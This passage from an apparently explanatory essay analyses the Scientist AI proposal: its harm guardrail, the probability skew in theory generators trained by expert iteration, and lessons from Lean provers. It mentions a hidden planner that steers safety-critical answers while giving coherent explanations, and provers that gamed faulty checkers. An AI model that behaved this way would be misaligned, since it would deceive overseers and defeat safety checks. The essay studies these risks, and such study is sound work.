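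The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor must underestimate harm repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

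Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A planner would break that assumption, because a single mechanism could cause all the mistakes. Evariste, for instance, needed only one trick with rounding errors to "prove" every statement it tried. C would be large only if training made such a mechanism much more common. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards the consequences of an answer, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it, and nobody can currently calculate C or R for a real system. They also acknowledge that a planner inside the network could still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

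### Theories in the right proportions

Any correct proof of a theorem will do, so it does little harm if a prover always writes the same one. A theory generator, however, has to keep proposing several theories, each in proportion to its probability, and ordinary expert iteration would not train it to do this.

Suppose theory A should have a probability of 0.7 and theory B 0.3, and the generator starts by proposing them equally often. In each round, it writes 1,000 proposals. The loop keeps 70% of the copies of A and 30% of the copies of B, then retrains the generator on the copies it kept.

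| | Copies kept, A and B | New probability of A | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 350 and 150 | 70% | 30% |
| Round 2 | 490 and 90 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Round 3 | 592 and 47 | 92.7% | 7.3% |

The first round gives the right answer, but only because the generator started at even odds. Every round multiplies the odds in favor of A by 7/3, even when they are already correct. After ten rounds, the generator would propose B about once in 4,800 attempts.

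Suppose that B predicts that a drug is harmful, A predicts that it is safe, and a guardrail blocks anything with more than a 10% chance of harm. The correct estimate is 30%, so the guardrail should block the drug. After three rounds the estimate is 7.3%, even though neither the drug nor the evidence has changed, so the guardrail lets the drug through.

Dividing each score by the generator's current probability for that theory fixes the problem. In the second round, A gets 0.7/0.7 and B gets 0.3/0.3, so the loop keeps equal shares of both and the generator stays at 70%. (He and colleagues' extra reward for unlikely proofs pushes in the same direction, though it doesn't aim for particular proportions.) Alternatively, the training objective can penalize any mismatch between probabilities and scores. For two theories, a simple version is

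(log(p(A) / p(B)) − log(0.7 / 0.3))²

where p is the generator's probability. This is zero only at 70% and 30%. By this measure, the generator after two rounds of the uncorrected loop is exactly as far from the target as it was at the start, but on the other side. GFlowNet objectives are more elaborate but have the same aim. The 2026 paper doesn't require a particular method, only an objective whose single best solution is the correct set of probabilities.

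### When the score is wrong

Matching the scores works only if the scores are right. Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof with certainty, and when Evariste and NanoProof exploited faulty checkers, their developers could find and fix the faults. A theory's score has no such check, because a neural network usually has to estimate it. Calculating it exactly would mean summing over all the unobserved circumstances that could have produced the data, and there are too many to list.

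*AI and World Models* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that if neural networks can generate candidate proofs or Bayesian inferences, both can be verified reliably. That seems right for a calculation with every step written out, but it is harder to see how verification would work for a sum that nobody can compute.

Suppose a third theory, C, should score 0.001, compared with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, but the network overestimates it a thousandfold and gives it 1.0. A generator that matches the scores perfectly will then propose C half the time. More training will not help, because the generator already meets its objective. Matching the scores still limits the damage, since a generator trained to maximize its score would propose only C.

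A generator that tries a huge number of theories will probably also find some that the network scores too highly. The 2025 paper describes a similar problem in systems that plan with a learned model of the world. If the model is overconfident, planning finds "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by having Scientist AI track its uncertainty.

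The generator can also miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A missed proof leaves a theorem visibly unproved, but if a theory generator never finds theory B, its rival A appears to be certain. The researchers suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, which would at least keep it from overlooking those.

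### How far the evidence from provers carries over

A theory generator will probably learn much as a prover does. Both replace slow search with a network's quick proposals, and Bengio and colleagues compare the extra computation they plan to use at answer time to AlphaGo's tree search. Reaper-1 came to need far less search, apparently because it made better proposals and took larger proof steps, and no published study has found internal search in a Lean prover. A theory generator could improve in the same way, by learning which kinds of theory suit which kinds of data.

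The short-term version of Scientist AI would most resemble recent provers, because it would be a fine-tuned version of an existing language model, as most of them are. Those provers got much of their written reasoning from general models rather than from search. A theory generator built this way could also inherit reasoning habits, along with any goals the original model had picked up from human text. The long-term plan is to train from scratch to avoid this.

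However, the training objective could change what the network learns. Most provers imitate only successful paths, while a GFlowNet also learns how much worse the alternatives are. It also has to generate theories in the right proportions, starting from the first word. Suppose two theories begin with "A virus" and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, while a third begins with "A toxin" and has 0.4. The generator must start with "A virus" 60% of the time, although neither virus theory is more probable than the toxin theory. In effect, it needs the total probability of all the theories that could follow each opening.

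A prover needs only one continuation that works. Training a model to estimate a total over many continuations might encourage more internal comparison than prover training does, because looking ahead would help with the estimate. But a network could also learn to estimate such totals from similar cases, without examining any particular continuation.

Studying provers also reveals little about what goals a theory generator might develop. Provers are trained to write proofs that Lean accepts, and nothing they write during training can change what counts as a proof. Even clear evidence that a prover searches internally would not show whether a theory generator could come to care about what people do with its answers.

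A small experiment could at least test the effect of the objective. Researchers could choose a field small enough that they could list every theory and calculate its correct probability exactly. They would train one copy of a network by ordinary expert iteration and another to match the scores, then test both for look-ahead by changing their activations. If only the score-matching copy compared continuations internally, the results from provers would be a poor guide to theory generators.
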